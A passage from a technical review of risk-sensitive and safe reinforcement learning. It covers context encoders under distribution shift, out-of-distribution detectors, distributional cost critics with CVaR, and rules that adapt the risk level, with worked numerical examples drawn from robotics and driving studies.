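Another approach is to prepare several policies for different amounts of shift. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) train a set of adaptive policies, each against an adversary that can shift the task distribution by a different distance ε. At test time, their method, DiAMetR, tries the policies and increasingly selects those that get higher rewards. In four simulated tasks with four random seeds each, performance still fell as the test tasks moved further from the training distribution, but more slowly than with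 RL², VariBAD and a third method.

Ajay and colleagues also show why one fixed amount of robustness is a poor choice. In a simplified search for a hidden goal, the extra loss in a worst case is at least proportional to

c + 1/c − 2

where, for small shifts, c² is roughly the actual shift divided by the shift the policy trained for. If the two match, the factor is zero. If the policy trained for a shift four times too large or four times too small, the factor is 0.5 either way. However, DiAMetR needs 250 rounds of several episodes each to choose a policy, and nothing in the procedure limits the harm during those rounds. A physical car could not use it in this form.

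Other machines differ from the simulator in ways that its parameters don't represent. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) points out that methods for inferring simulator parameters usually assume a well-calibrated simulator, although even detailed simulators omit real effects. Its tests include a wheeled Jackal robot with a broken axle. An encoder trained only on different masses and frictions would have to describe that robot as an intact one with unusual mass or friction.

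### Environments that change during the drive

Old transitions become misleading when the environment changes. Suppose the encoder always uses the latest 128 transitions, or 6.4 seconds, and each transition gives a mean of 1 for some component of z on a dry road and −1 on a wet road, with equal variances. After 3.2 seconds on the wet road, a car moving at 25 metres per second has travelled 80 metres, but half the record still comes from the dry road. The belief then has a mean of 0 and the same variance as before the change, so nothing in it indicates a problem.

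A half-second record would contain only wet-road transitions after 12.5 metres of wet road. But it would hold ten transitions instead of 128, making the variance about 13 times as large. The engineer has to trade reaction speed against accuracy.

Chen and colleagues' experiments change the environment only between episodes, although their paper's title suggests a test of this problem. CASRL also empties its record at the start of each episode, so the tests measure how quickly it infers a new environment when it has no misleading old data. Over ten random seeds, CASRL had fewer violations and higher returns than a method using MAML. Part of the improvement came from also requiring each plan to be safe according to a fixed model from earlier training, which does not depend on the inferred context. This requirement significantly reduced violations with little loss of reward.

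*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts changes in the context and sets safety constraints for the expected conditions. It also handles changes from one episode to the next. A forecast might help with brakes that wear down gradually, but it would hardly help with an unexpected patch of ice.

### Encoders that recognise the driver

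A transition depends on both the environment and the policy that chose the action. If the driving style is different in each training environment, an encoder can tell the environments apart by style alone. This shortcut fails when a different policy drives.

The risk is greatest in offline training, where the encoder learns from existing recordings. In *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation*, Guan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in six simulated tasks, such as a four-legged robot that must stay inside a winding safe zone. Each variant of a task had a different safe zone or speed limit, so the robot moved differently in the recordings. With a cost limit of 1, they compared the average cost during training with the cost after the robot had to infer the variant from its own new experience.

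| Method | Training phase | Variant inferred from new experience | True variant given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.65 | 3.86 | 0.53 |
| PEARL | 1.85 | 4.66 | not tested |
| COSTA | 0.43 | 0.45 | not needed |

FOCAL trains its encoder to place different variants far apart. Its average cost was within the limit when the policy received the true variant, but nearly four times the limit when the encoder inferred it. Most of the excess therefore comes from wrong inference.

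Guan and colleagues' method, COSTA, uses altered recordings to train the encoder to rely on costs instead of the style of movement. It keeps a recording's states and actions but replaces the costs with those of another variant, and the encoder must produce a different z. It also gives recordings from another variant the original variant's costs, for which the encoder must produce a z similar to the original.

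Guan and colleagues tested context encoders by letting the same policy act in every variant of the environment. COSTA's encoder partly separated the variants, while the others mixed them up completely. This test is useful for any context encoder, but the results are only indirect evidence about brakes or friction because the variants differed in their costs, not their dynamics.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes actions from the encoder's input. This removes one sign of the policy's style, although speeds and distances still reflect how the policy drives. It can also remove information the encoder needs. A car that slows by 2 m/s² may have strong brakes and a light command or weak brakes and a full command, and the encoder cannot tell which without the command.

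### When caution changes the evidence

A policy that becomes more cautious while z is uncertain also changes the transitions from which the encoder infers z, which can create two feedback loops. Both loops are hypotheses based on the mechanisms above, and no experiment appears to have tested either directly.

Caution can keep a policy from gathering the information that would let it be less cautious. A car that is uncertain about friction brakes gently, but gentle braking does not reveal the friction, so the car stays uncertain. If its belief correctly reflects that uncertainty, the car remains slow but safe. However, a belief computed as a product of Gaussians may narrow during the gentle driving, so the car speeds up although it has learned nothing about the road.

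Breaking the loop takes a deliberate test. Abouagour and Min calculated how many practice throws a simulated dart-throwing robot should make, given a penalty for each throw. Five were best if the penalty was equivalent to losing less than 0.06 centimetres of accuracy, and none were best if it was above 1.2 centimetres. For a car, the drawbacks of braking hard for a moment as a test include the risk of being hit from behind.

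The other loop involves driving style. During training, cars with strong brakes probably drive faster, so the encoder may treat speed as a sign of strong brakes. If the risk level η falls, a car with weak brakes drives faster, the encoder infers strong brakes, and the policy drives faster still. Raising η would have the opposite effect and could make a car with strong brakes needlessly slow.

The closest evidence for this loop comes from a variant of COSTA in which Guan and colleagues kept the encoder but collected the new experience by posterior sampling instead of their own selection procedure. The average cost rose from 0.40 to 1.43 in one task and from 0 to 5.60 in another, though the results varied widely between runs. How the robot collects its data can therefore determine whether it stays within the limit. The experiment did not vary the risk level. Training the encoder on driving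 at many risk levels should weaken the link between speed and inferred brakes.

### What a detector can catch

A simple check on the length of the record catches the case of too few transitions. Detecting unfamiliar dynamics is harder. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use disagreement between critics. Their method, UARL, trains several critics to be accurate on data from the normal simulator. On data from a slightly altered simulator, an extra term in the loss penalises each critic for matching its own target, which drives their predictions apart. The detector then computes the variance of the critics' predictions,

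σ² = (1/N) Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)²

where Q̄ is their average, and raises an alarm if σ² exceeds the level that covers 95% of familiar data.

In one simulated test, the friction jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 in the middle of a run. UARL's variance rose sharply above the threshold, but the variance of three other methods did not. The comparison gives UARL an advantage, because the other methods had already trained on data with a friction of 0.8.

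Danesh and colleagues also used the detector to decide whether a policy was ready for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot and measured how much two critics disagreed on those recordings. When the policy being tested had been trained with added masses between −1 and 1 kilogram, the variance between the critics was above the threshold, so they did not approve the policy. After training with −3 to 3 kilograms, the variance was below the threshold. They widened the range of ground friction in the same way. The approved policy then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and smooth terrazzo, including trials with a 3-kilogram load. The trials don't show whether the rejected policy would have failed, because only the approved one was run.

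The method varies one parameter at a time and needs recordings that represent the conditions of use. Ten runs on dry floors would not reveal a problem on wet floors. Danesh and colleagues add that variance alone cannot distinguish a real shift from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the chance in the environment that no amount of data removes. The detector is meant to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

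*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement, but between models that predict the next state and reward from z. These models all receive the same z, so if z is wrong but familiar, and the car is in a familiar state, they may agree on a wrong prediction.

An encoder that recognises the driver can therefore be wrong without being detected, because each transition looks normal. The same can happen when an encoder mistakes one cause for another. The platoon's state does not include the slope of the road. On a 10% climb, a car whose brakes slow it by 9 m/s² on the flat slows by about 10, exactly like a car with stronger brakes on a level road. The encoder infers the stronger brakes, and no detector that reads the same transitions can detect the error. From 25 metres per second, the car stops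 in 31 metres on the climb but needs 39 on an equally steep descent.

Abouagour and Min prove that if two environments produce identical histories, any rule based only on the history must allow attempts equally often in both. If 70% of cases come from one environment and 30% from the other, and no action succeeds in both, at least 30% of the attempts any such rule allows will fail. The proof does not cover cars that can slow down, because a low enough speed is safe in both environments. It also holds only for a fixed way of collecting data. A car that brakes hard once, while the gaps ahead and behind are large, produces different histories on dry and slippery roads, so a detector can tell the roads apart.

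## Learning the distribution of costs and choosing a risk level

If z may be wrong, a policy can leave a margin by planning for worse-than-average outcomes. An ordinary cost critic predicts only the average future cost. Suppose a car can either keep its distance, which always leads to a future cost of 7, or close up to the car ahead, which leads to one of ten equally likely costs: 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8, 14 and 24. These ten also average 7, so an ordinary critic gives both manoeuvres the same value. A *distributional critic* predicts the probability of each possible future cost, so it can distinguish the manoeuvre that always leads to a cost of 7 from the one that could lead to a cost of 24.

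### From an average to a distribution

An ordinary critic's estimates for successive steps should satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = E[c + γQ(s′, a′)]

where c is the cost of the present step, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The *distributional Bellman equation* drops the average:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ c + γZ(s′, a′)

Z is the future cost, which is random, and =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose a step costs 1, γ is 0.9, and the cost from the next step onwards is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The future cost is then either 1 or 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. A distributional critic learns both values, while an ordinary critic learns only their average, 10.

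Han and Feng prove that this recursion still converges when the critic also receives z. For a fixed policy and a fixed z, each exact update multiplies the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, 45 updates remove at least nine tenths of the initial error. In practice, a neural network only approximates each update, and the policy changes throughout training.

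### Quantiles and the loss that finds them

A network cannot store a distribution exactly, so most current methods describe it by its *quantiles*. The cost is at or below the τ-quantile with probability τ. In the example, the 0.75-quantile is 8, because seven of the ten costs are below 8 and two are above it.

Training with a squared error would lead the network to the average. To find a quantile, it uses the *quantile regression loss*, which treats errors in the two directions differently. With δ as the target minus the prediction, the loss is

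ρ_τ(δ) = τ|δ| if δ is positive, and (1 − τ)|δ| if δ is negative

For τ = 0.75, each unit of underprediction adds 0.75 to the loss, and each unit of overprediction adds 0.25. Suppose the prediction for the ten costs is 7, with three costs above it and seven below. Raising it slightly reduces the loss on the three higher costs by 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 per unit and increases the loss on the seven lower ones by 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 per unit, so training raises the prediction. At 9, with two costs above and eight below, the same rates are 1.5 and 2, so training lowers it. The prediction settles at 8, the 0.75-quantile.

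In reinforcement learning, the targets come from the critic's own estimates for the next step. The training program draws one fraction τ for the present step and another, τ′, for the next, and computes

δ = c + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a)

If the step's cost is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next-step quantile is 10, the target is 10. A current estimate of 6 is 4 too low. This error adds 3.6 to the loss if the network is estimating the 0.9-quantile, but only 0.4 if it is estimating the 0.1-quantile.

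Older methods fix the list of quantiles in advance. An *implicit quantile network* (IQN), which Will Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes τ as an input, so one network can estimate any quantile. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical design. Its network computes the cosines of 64 different multiples of τ and uses them to rescale the features it computes from the robot's observations and action. For each transition, the program draws 16 values of τ and 16 of τ′, and trains on all 256 pairs. Because these values are random, the network learns a continuous curve and can estimate the 0.873-quantile as readily as the median.

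Han and Feng use such networks for both of their critics. Like most others, they replace the quantile loss with a *Huber* version, which squares small errors. This makes training smoother, but the networks no longer learn the exact quantiles.

### The average of the worst cases

A single quantile contains no information about how bad the cases beyond it are. If the largest of the ten costs were 104 instead of 24, the 0.75-quantile would still be 8. CVaR averages everything beyond the quantile. For costs, at risk level η, it is

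Q_c^η(s, a) = average of Z_τ(s, a) over all τ from η to 1

To compute it, the program draws several values of τ between η and 1 and averages the network's answers. For the ten costs and a limit of 10, the result is:

| Risk level η | Cases in the average | Average cost | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | 7 | Met |
| 0.4 | Worst six | 10 | Just met |
| 0.5 | Worst half | 11.2 | Broken |
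| 0.8 | Worst fifth | 19 | Broken |
| 0.9 | Worst one | 24 | Broken |

The manoeuvre is the same in every row. Whether it counts as safe depends on the risk level η, so a statement that a policy meets its cost limit is incomplete without η.

Papers define the risk level in different ways. A cautious policy is based on the worst outcomes, which are in the upper tail of a cost distribution but the lower tail of a reward distribution. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) average the highest share α of costs, so a smaller α is more cautious. Han and Feng's η is 1 − α, so a larger η is more cautious. Choi and colleagues average the lowest share β of rewards, so a smaller β is more cautious. In *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use η,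 but for the share of lowest rewards, so their η = 0.1 is very cautious, whereas Han and Feng's η = 0.1 is nearly risk-neutral.

### A risk level fixed during training

Yang and colleagues put CVaR directly into the constraint. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), first appeared in a 2021 conference paper, *WCSAC*. It replaces the expected cost in the Lagrangian with the average over the worst share α, so training favours actions with a high value of

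Q_r(s, a) − λ CVaR_α(s, a)

and raises the price λ whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit d. An engineer chooses α before training and has to train again to change it.

The method's success depends on how the critic represents the distribution. One version assumes a bell curve, for which CVaR has a simple formula,

CVaR_α = mean + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) × standard deviation

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The ten costs have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 6.6. The formula gives 12.3 for the worst half, slightly more than the true 11.2, but only 16.3 for the worst fifth, where the true average is 19. For the worst tenth it gives 18.6 instead of 24. The bell curve thus underestimates the risk most when the engineer asks for the most caution.

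Yang and colleagues observed the same in a toy problem in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. Spies who gather too little information retire early, so the total costs form two clusters. The bell-curve critic met the limit for α between 0.7 and 1 and increasingly exceeded it at smaller values. A second version of WCSAC, which uses an implicit quantile network, met the limit at every α tested.

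They then compared the two critics on simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25. The table averages ten training runs.

| Method | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | Worst-half cost | CarButton: return | Mean cost | Worst-half cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| Bell curve, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Bell curve, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
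| Quantiles, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Quantiles, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

With quantiles and α = 0.5, WCSAC brought the average of the worst half of costs below the limit on both tasks. This lowered the return on PointGoal by about 40% compared with the risk-neutral quantile version. On CarButton, both quantile versions did almost none of the task.

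The bell-curve versions exceeded even the limit on mean cost. Their penalty multiplier λ soon settled at a low value, apparently because the critic estimated a cost below the limit when the real cost was above it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticises WCSAC in general for relying on the critic's estimate to set the multiplier. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak to correct the policy. The paper instead sets the multiplier from the measured costs of completed episodes.

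Tetteh and Fleming later tested WCSAC against a stricter standard, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, it met the standard on two of four tasks. They also built their own controllers with a quantile cost critic for PointGoal. As they tightened the constraint, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost over the worst tenth stayed above about 130. This is worse than the result in the table, where the worst half of episodes had an average cost of 22.6, so the worst tenth could average at most 113. Tetteh and Fleming trained for at most one million steps, compared with 4.5 million for Yang and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

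### One policy for many risk levels

A robot may need to be cautious in a crowd and bolder in a narrow passage. An engineer can train one policy for both situations by making the risk level an input. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) is an early example that gives the risk level to both the policy and the critic.

Choi and colleagues use this design in RC-DSAC, for a wheeled robot that drives past obstacles to a series of waypoints. The program draws one risk level β between 0 and 1 for each training episode. When the networks later learn from the recorded transitions, the program can draw a new β for each one, so a single near miss trains the policy at many levels of caution. This *resampling* led to fewer collisions than keeping each episode's original β.

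The table shows results in 50 simulated environments that the policy had not seen in training. The RC-DSAC rows differ only in risk level. The robot had either a narrow forward view or sparse readings from all around.

| Policy | Narrow view: collisions per episode | Reward | Sparse readings: collisions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, β = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| RC-DSAC, β = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
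| RC-DSAC, β = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| RC-DSAC, β = 1 (risk-neutral) | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Ordinary critic | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

Collisions fell steadily as the policy became more cautious when readings were sparse. With the narrow view, the most cautious setting had slightly more collisions than the second most cautious and a clearly lower reward. Part of the improvement over the ordinary critic did not come from caution, because even the risk-neutral setting cut collisions from 1.62 to 0.55. Doubling the collision penalty in a separate risk-neutral method was less effective, with 1.58 collisions with the narrow view and 0.81 with sparse readings.

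Choi and colleagues also ran the policies on a real robot in an office, once in each direction along a 54-metre course. The policy with an ordinary critic collided three times on the way out and twice on the way back. RC-DSAC had no collisions at β = 0.25 and one at β = 0.75. Policies trained for a single risk level had none, but the one trained at β = 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, compared with 107 and 114 for RC-DSAC at the same level. The test shows that the policies work on hardware, but two runs per setting are too few to rank the risk levels.

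### Step-climbing with a four-legged robot

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained one walking policy for the four-legged ANYmal, with risk levels from cautious to risk-seeking. Their main measure of risk is the *Wang* measure, which reweights all outcomes instead of discarding the good ones. The lowest share τ of returns receives the total weight

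g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

With β = 0, the worst fifth of outcomes has a weight of 0.2, as in an ordinary average. With β = 1, its weight rises to 0.56, and the better outcomes have the remaining 0.44. In simulation, this measure led to higher returns than CVaR. Schneider and colleagues suspect that CVaR makes training less stable because it ignores part of the distribution.

They told the real robot to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second and counted what happened in 45 tries. The counts below follow from the percentages in their results. (Their text gives seven tries per setting on the low step and eight on the high one, but the percentages only fit the reverse. Their table also labels β = −1.5 as cautious, although by their formula negative values are risk-seeking.)

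| Setting | 27 cm step: refused | Failed | Climbed | 41 cm step: refused | Failed | Climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot never managed to climb the high step, and caution prevented almost all failures there by keeping the robot where it was. On the low step, the cautious setting failed in four of eight tries and the risk-seeking setting in three. A difference of one try means little, but the low step gives no evidence that caution made an attempt safer. The robot had to either stay put or commit to the climb, and a hesitant attempt could also fail, so more caution does not guarantee fewer failures on every obstacle.

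Schneider and colleagues also tried to get the same range of behaviour by changing the rewards. One version scaled the reward for following the speed command. At the most cautious setting this reward was zero, and the robot learned to stand still.

Neither RC-DSAC nor the ANYmal controller has a separate cost or a limit d. Their risk level determines how pessimistically they estimate future reward, which includes penalties for collisions or hard impacts. An operator can change the level during a run, but no setting corresponds to a specified maximum cost. WCSAC has a cost limit, but its risk level is fixed. Han and Feng combine a cost limit with an adjustable risk level by training a risk-neutral policy and using the cost critic to correct its actions after deployment. In all these designs, a person or an automatic rule still has to choose the risk level.

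### The worst steps and the worst episodes

A cost limit normally applies to a whole episode, whereas a critic estimates only the cost from the current state onward. Minimising the tail of the future cost at every step can therefore worsen the tail of the episode's total cost.

Suppose the first half of a drive costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on traffic. For the second half, the car can drive carefully, which always costs 6, or briskly, which costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. The engineer wants the worst half of all drives to cost no more than 15 on average. At the midpoint, the worst half of outcomes for the rest of the drive costs an average of 6 for careful driving and 0.2 × 20/0.5 = 8 for brisk driving. A policy based only on future cost therefore drives carefully whether the first half cost 0 or 10.

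| Second half of the drive | Average total cost | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 11 | 16 |
| Always brisk | 9 | 16 |
| Careful after 0, brisk after 10 | 10 | 14 |

Only the last policy meets the limit. After a bad start, the drive is already in the worst half, and brisk driving lowers that half's average because it has the lowest expected cost. After a good start, careful driving keeps the total at 6 and out of the worst half. The car's speed and gap may be the same at the midpoint in both cases, so the policy must also take the cost so far as an input.

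This follows from another way to write CVaR:

CVaR_α(C) = minimum over b of b + E[max(C − b, 0)]/α

The number b acts as a threshold, and only the cost above it counts, in full. For the last policy, the best b is 10. One drive in ten exceeds it, by 20, which gives 10 + 0.1 × 20/0.5 = 14. A car that has incurred no cost should avoid exceeding 10, while one that has already reached 10 should minimise its expected cost.

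Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that adding the cost so far to the state is enough to find the best policy for the CVaR of a whole episode. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the cost so far links each later decision to the distribution that the policy faced at the start. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) finds a near-optimal policy by searching over a grid of starting budgets. Training is harder with this approach because the learning signal arrives only at the end of an episode, when the total cost is known. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads that signal over the earlier steps. The nine numbers in the platoon's state do not include the cost so far, so its policy cannot make the distinction in the table.

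A different method applies CVaR again at every step:

CVaR(c₁ + CVaR(c₂ + CVaR(c₃ + …)))

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) distinguishes such a *nested* measure from a *static* one, which evaluates the episode's total once. Queeney and Benosman's RAMU is also nested, but it applies its risk measure across different models of the dynamics. The nested form fits the Bellman equation without tracking a running total, but it can be far more pessimistic. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 10 with probability 0.2. The average total is 20, and the worst fifth of episodes averages about 38. The nested measure takes the worst fifth of outcomes at every step, where the cost is always 10, so it gives 100, a total that occurs in about one episode in ten million.

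The nested measure is better suited to avoiding catastrophic states than to limiting the total cost of an episode. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a medical treatment plan, where the static measure favours the option with better results in general and the nested measure favours the option less likely to lead to a catastrophic state. If the nested measure were used to limit an episode's total cost, it would rule out many policies that meet the limit.

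WCSAC lies between these two. Its critic uses the ordinary recursion, so its estimate from the first state covers the tail of the entire future cost, but its constraint applies the same limit again in every later state. The critic also discounts future costs, so Yang and colleagues convert the episode limit to a discounted one by assuming that costs arrive evenly. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode becomes 2.5. Just before a crash that incurs a cost of 10 at once, the discounted future cost exceeds this limit, although the episode's total may stay below 25. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is approximate.

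Tetteh and Fleming call the tail of the critic's cost distribution and the tail of episode costs "not interchangeable", and they tried to control the episode tail directly. One approach gave the policy its remaining budget as an input, and another set the multiplier from the ten most recent episodes. On PointGoal, neither brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. Several methods did so on the running tasks, and on two of these tasks even a critic that averaged all its cost quantiles was enough. In their experiments, success depended more on the task than on the risk measure. The running robots had many ways to be both fast and safe, but on one navigation task only 7% of episodes were safe, even with Tetteh and Fleming's best-equipped controller.

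### Quantiles that collapse

Everything so far depends on the critic's quantiles being roughly correct, and Zhang and colleagues describe a reason they may not be. Computing the same quantiles exactly for the previous step takes more information than a finite set of quantiles contains, so each update adds a small error. These errors can accumulate until the predicted distribution shrinks towards its average, and the Huber loss makes this worse.

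They show it on a chain of four states in which only the last gives a reward, usually near −2 or near 2. Nothing random happens before the reward, so the prediction at the first state should be almost as wide as at the last, but the standard network's prediction is much too narrow. In a cost critic, this narrowing would bring the average of the worst fifth of outcomes close to the overall average, so raising η would add little caution.

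Their remedy adds a correction to each target. In its simplest form it is

Δ(τ) = ε(2τ − 1)

With ε = 0.5, the target for the 0.9-quantile rises by 0.4, the target for the 0.1-quantile falls by 0.4, and the median stays the same. This widens the distribution without changing its average. The strength ε decreases during training. Zhang and colleagues report better results than other quantile methods in risk-sensitive navigation and Atari games. The correction depends only on τ and ε, so it widens the prediction equally in dangerous and harmless states. It can offset a general collapse but adds no information about where the real risks are.

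### Checking predicted risks against real outcomes

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested whether distributional critics predict real differences in risk. It covered 33 training runs on small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, with three types of critic: QR-DQN, which uses fixed quantiles; C51, which learns probabilities for fixed outcome values; and IQN.

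For each run, Prasad looked for states where the critic predicted a trade-off between the two best actions, with one better in bad cases and the other better in good cases. The measure of a trade-off is

Δ = W(Z₁, Z₂) − |mean₁ − mean₂|

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions. If one action always returns 5 and the other returns 3 or 7, W is 2, the means are equal, and Δ is 2. If the other action returns 6 or 8, W is again 2 but so is the difference in means. Δ is then zero, because the second action is better in every case and caution does not change the choice.

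Prasad saved copies of the game at 49 states per run, restarted each copy 2,000 times for each of the two actions, and recorded the real returns. Prasad counted a prediction as refuted if its Δ was larger than these returns could plausibly support. Two earlier versions of the audit had given convincing but wrong results. In one, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart produced the same future and there appeared to be no real risk. The other used only 200 restarts, and two thirds of the predictions appeared to be confirmed because of random variation.

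The table gives the share of refuted predictions among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad could not confirm any of the predicted trade-offs in these games. QR-DQN's predictions were refuted about as often when Prasad shuffled them at random among the states. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the critic still predicted a wide range of returns.

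The audit can detect real risk. As a control, Prasad built a corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average reward, and can see how much is at stake. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs there, and 96 to 100% at every size in a version with much smaller gambles. The critic picked the safer action in at least 99% of the states with a clear difference. Quantile critics can therefore learn real risks when these are simple and visible.

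Acting on the predicted CVaR helped in some games and did harm in others. In the most strongly flagged states with a clear difference in risk, choosing by QR-DQN's worst-tenth estimate gave the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher average. In Seaquest the figures were 34% and 63%, and in Asterix the worst-tenth estimate was close to chance. Prasad found nothing in the critic's output that would let a user tell which case applied.

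Prasad tried three repairs, but none succeeded. When QR-DQN was trained to choose actions by CVaR, the audit refuted 88 to 98% of the strongest predictions. Averaging five critics lowered the refutation rate in Breakout and Asterix and produced eight confirmed predictions in Breakout, but none in the other two games. Recalibration, which rescales predictions to match measured outcomes, passed the audit only because it shrank the predicted trade-offs until none remained. Prasad concludes that these predictions lack the information about risk, so rescaling cannot recover it.

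These results do not transfer directly to a car's cost critic because the games have few actions, their critics predict reward, and no robot was involved. The games also contain hardly any real trade-offs of the size the critics predicted, so most of the errors are false alarms. Under a cost limit, a false alarm wastes reward, but a missed tail leads to violations, and the audit provides little evidence about missed tails outside the corridor. The audit also compares two actions and ignores errors common to both, so a critic could rank two braking manoeuvres correctly and still underestimate the worst-fifth cost of each by half.

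Han and Feng's cost critic is an IQN, one of the three types in the audit. Their platoon runs in a simulator that could restart from saved states, so the same kind of check should be possible there. It would not be possible on a physical car, because nobody can repeat the same traffic situation 2,000 times.

### Tails that exist only in the simulator

Even a perfect cost critic predicts only the costs that occur in its training environments. If the simulated drivers always brake on time, none of its predicted quantiles will reflect the cost of colliding with a distracted driver. Han and Feng mention a related problem with training on recordings of real driving, where a lack of edge cases can make the estimated tails inaccurate.

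The risks that a higher η protects against also depend on z. If a manoeuvre costs 10 with strong brakes and 30 with weak ones, and z doesn't distinguish the two cases, the critic predicts 30 at η = 0.5 instead of the average of 20. Raising η then protects the car against weak brakes that z does not yet reflect.

If the car has weak brakes but the encoder infers strong ones, the critic predicts the range of costs for strong brakes. Suppose the ten predicted costs range from 2 to 24, while the same manoeuvre with weak brakes costs 30 on average. At η = 0.9 the critic predicts 24, which is still below the real average. In steady traffic the ten predicted costs might all be close to 7, and then no value of η would make the car noticeably more careful.

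## Rules that change the risk level as uncertainty changes

The best risk level may differ between environments. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid world where an agent had to cross a strip of lava through a gap while the wind sometimes turned it the wrong way. They computed the distribution of returns for a light south wind, which turned the agent 25% of the time, and used the same distribution to choose actions in other winds. The agent judged each action by the average of the worst fraction α of its returns. An α of 1 is therefore risk-neutral, and η = 1 − α.

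| Wind | Best α | Failures at the best α | Average over all α | Failures at the worst α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

(Their text assigns the last two values of α to the opposite winds.) Schubert and colleagues see no pattern in the best values and conclude that users could not easily pick the right one in advance. However, each failure rate comes from only 100 episodes, so chance alone could explain the differences. Ten risk levels with the same true failure rate of 27% would typically show rates from about 20% to about 34%. Their later experiments with simulated robots are better evidence that the best value varies. α = 0.25 worked well for a four-legged robot and poorly for a one-legged one, while α = 0.75 did the opposite.

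A rule that automatically adjusts the risk level α needs a signal and a mapping from that signal to α. The signal may measure uncertainty about the environment, randomness within it, or only how close the robot is to danger.

### Novelty of the state

The rule that Schubert and colleagues propose, ARA (Automatic Risk Adaptation), makes a policy more cautious in unfamiliar states. It uses two extra networks. One, f, has random weights that never change. The other, g, learns to reproduce f's output in the states the robot visits. Its error is

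u(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

which is small in states that g has seen often and larger in new ones. The program divides u by its running average and sets

α = e^(−u)

An error of 0.1 gives α = 0.90, an average error of 1 gives 0.37, and an error of 2 gives 0.14.

Schubert and colleagues also tried α = 1 − u and α = 1 − u². With either, the simulated four-legged robot hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps. They attribute the exponential rule's success to its sensitivity to small errors, but 1 − u falls just as steeply near u = 0 and is lower everywhere else. The alternatives more likely failed because both reach α = 0 when the error is average, which makes the policy depend only on the worst possible outcome.

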